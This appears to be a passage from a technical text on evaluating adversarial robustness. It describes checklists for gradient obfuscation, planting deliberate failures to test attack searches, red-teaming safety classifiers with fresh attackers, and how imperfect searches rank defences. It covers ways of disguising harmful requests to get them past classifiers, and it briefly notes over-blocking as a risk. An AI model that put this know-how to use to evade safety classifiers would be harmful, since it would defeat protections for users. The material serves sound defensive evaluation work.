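Developers can test the search itself before relying on its result. Athalye and colleagues listed several signs that an attack relies on misleading gradients, and later researchers turned the list into a standard set of checks. The table adds two checks that also work when people or language models do the searching.

| Check | What a bad result shows | What a good result can't show |
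|---|---|---|
| Success rises with the search budget, then levels off | If it is still rising at the end, the search was too short | A level curve may mean that the search is stuck |
| A gradient-free search does no better than a gradient search | If it does better, the gradients are misleading | Both may miss the same failures |
| With unlimited edits, the search always succeeds | If it doesn't, the search is faulty | How well it searches when edits are limited |
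| A fresh team or a held-out attack does no better | If it does better, the old attacker's habits were limiting the search | The newcomers may share those habits |
| The search finds deliberately planted failures | If it misses them, it probably misses real ones | Real failures may be harder to find |

The third check needs some adapting for text. An attacker that may change a request without limit can replace the request with a soup recipe, which any usable classifier accepts. Accepting the recipe isn't a real failure, because the text is no longer harmful. But if the attack program can't get even a soup recipe accepted, it has a bug, and its failure to find disguised requests is not evidence that the classifier catches them.

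*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) is a typical published use of the gradient checks. Accuracy was 76% under a one-step attack and 44% under a multi-step one, so the extra steps found more failures. Attacks transferred from another network were weaker than direct ones, leaving accuracy at 59%. Doubling the permitted change to a pixel three times lowered accuracy from 44% to 11%, then 0.5%, then 0%. Random sampling around the images that had survived found no failures, but it used only 100 points per image, whereas Athalye and colleagues had suggested 100,000 or more.

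Passing these checks is weaker evidence than many researchers assume. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and that had passed all five of the usual checks. In one comparison, the noise raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 65.4% to 70.3%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than without the defence. They recommend adding this attack to the checks for random defences, but warn that the checks may still miss some cases.

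*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another flaw that can pass the usual checks. One part of the attack's objective can outweigh the rest and pull the search in a poor direction, even when the gradients are accurate. For one defence with this flaw, unlimited edits succeeded every time, random sampling found nothing, and the gradient-free search did slightly worse than the gradient attack (38% against 40%). All of these are good results by the usual standard. The 2019 defence whose accuracy later fell to 0.7% had also passed checks of this kind.

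Athalye and colleagues had warned from the start that their list might not cover every case. Failing a check on the list is a good reason to distrust a search, but passing the checks rules out only some of the known ways a search can go wrong.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) offers a systematic version of the fourth check. It fine-tunes a copy of a chatbot on one attacker's prompts, attacks that copy with the other attackers, and repeats this for each attacker. It counts distinct successful attacks as well as the success rate, so an attacker can't score well by repeating one trick. The training data consist of attack prompts paired with a refusal, so developers who use the method should also measure over-blocking.

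Fresh people can reveal a great deal too, as Redwood learned when a team member wrote the exploding-eyes passage.

### Planting failures

The most direct way to check a search is to plant failures and see whether it finds them. Zimmermann and colleagues do this for image classifiers by replacing the network's last layer. The new layer gives one answer for an ordinary image and slight variations of it, and a different answer for chosen points at the edge of the changes the attack is allowed to make. Each image therefore has at least one failure that the attack could find. The researchers then rerun the original attack on the modified network, and the attack passes if it finds a failure for at least 95% of images.

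Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 peer-reviewed defences whose original evaluations were all flawed. The test detected flaws in 11 of those evaluations. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defences, and the team broke the other two themselves.

For one of the two defences, the original attack found the planted failures only 4% of the time. A bug in the code had let some of the network's settings change during the attack. After the bug was fixed and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted failures every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack aimed at both the detector and the classifier cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

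Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the network's current answer instead of moving it away from the right one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified network starts with no mistakes. In the other, the planted failures were so easy to find that random guessing found more than 75% of them. Testers should always compare the real attack with random guessing, and make the planted failures harder if guessing does nearly as well.

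Some attacks failed the test and still broke a defence, because even a poor search can find real failures. The test matters when a search finds little or nothing.

Developers of a safety classifier could do something similar by training a copy with deliberate blind spots. They might pick 20 ways of disguising harmful requests, label requests disguised in those ways as harmless in the copy's training data, and give the copy to attackers without telling them which disguises were chosen. If the attackers find only five, their failure to break the real classifier is weak evidence that it is robust. Even if they find all 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of similar blind spots, by the calculation in the previous section. Real failures that have survived several rounds of adversarial training are also likely to be harder to find than planted ones, because earlier rounds removed the easy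 ones.

### When imperfect searches still rank classifiers

An imperfect search may still be good enough to show which of two classifiers is safer. For example, researchers compare defences for image classifiers using AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes as the standard way to evaluate robustness reliably. Adversarial training did well in the 2018 retests. Among approaches without formal guarantees, Zimmermann and colleagues still counted it in 2022 as the only one that later attacks had not circumvented.

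Suppose some disguise exists that would get 40% of harmful requests past classifier A, and 20% past classifier B. A search that finds half of the failures in each reports 20% and 10%, which is the right order. If it finds only a fifth of A's failures and half of B's, it reports 8% and 10%, and the developers choose the worse classifier. In general, if $r$ is the true share of requests with a working disguise and $d$ is the share of these that the search finds, the order is right when

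$$d_A r_A > d_B r_B.$$

Here B has half as many failures as A, so the order reverses only if the search is more than twice as good at finding B's failures as A's. If B had only a tenth fewer failures, a small difference in $d$ would reverse the order.

In the reinforcement learning study, the classifier trained by reinforcement learning alone ranked first of four under the multi-step gradient attack. It fell to third under the gradient-free search, behind both adversarially trained classifiers.

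A ranking is most reliable when the classifiers share a design, the attackers have adapted to each classifier, and the gap is large. It is least reliable when only one classifier has trained against the attacker, because training can lower $d$ for that classifier without changing it for the other. This happens when developers use the loop's own attacker to compare a classifier before and after retraining. They should instead use an attacker that neither version has trained against, even if it is weaker.
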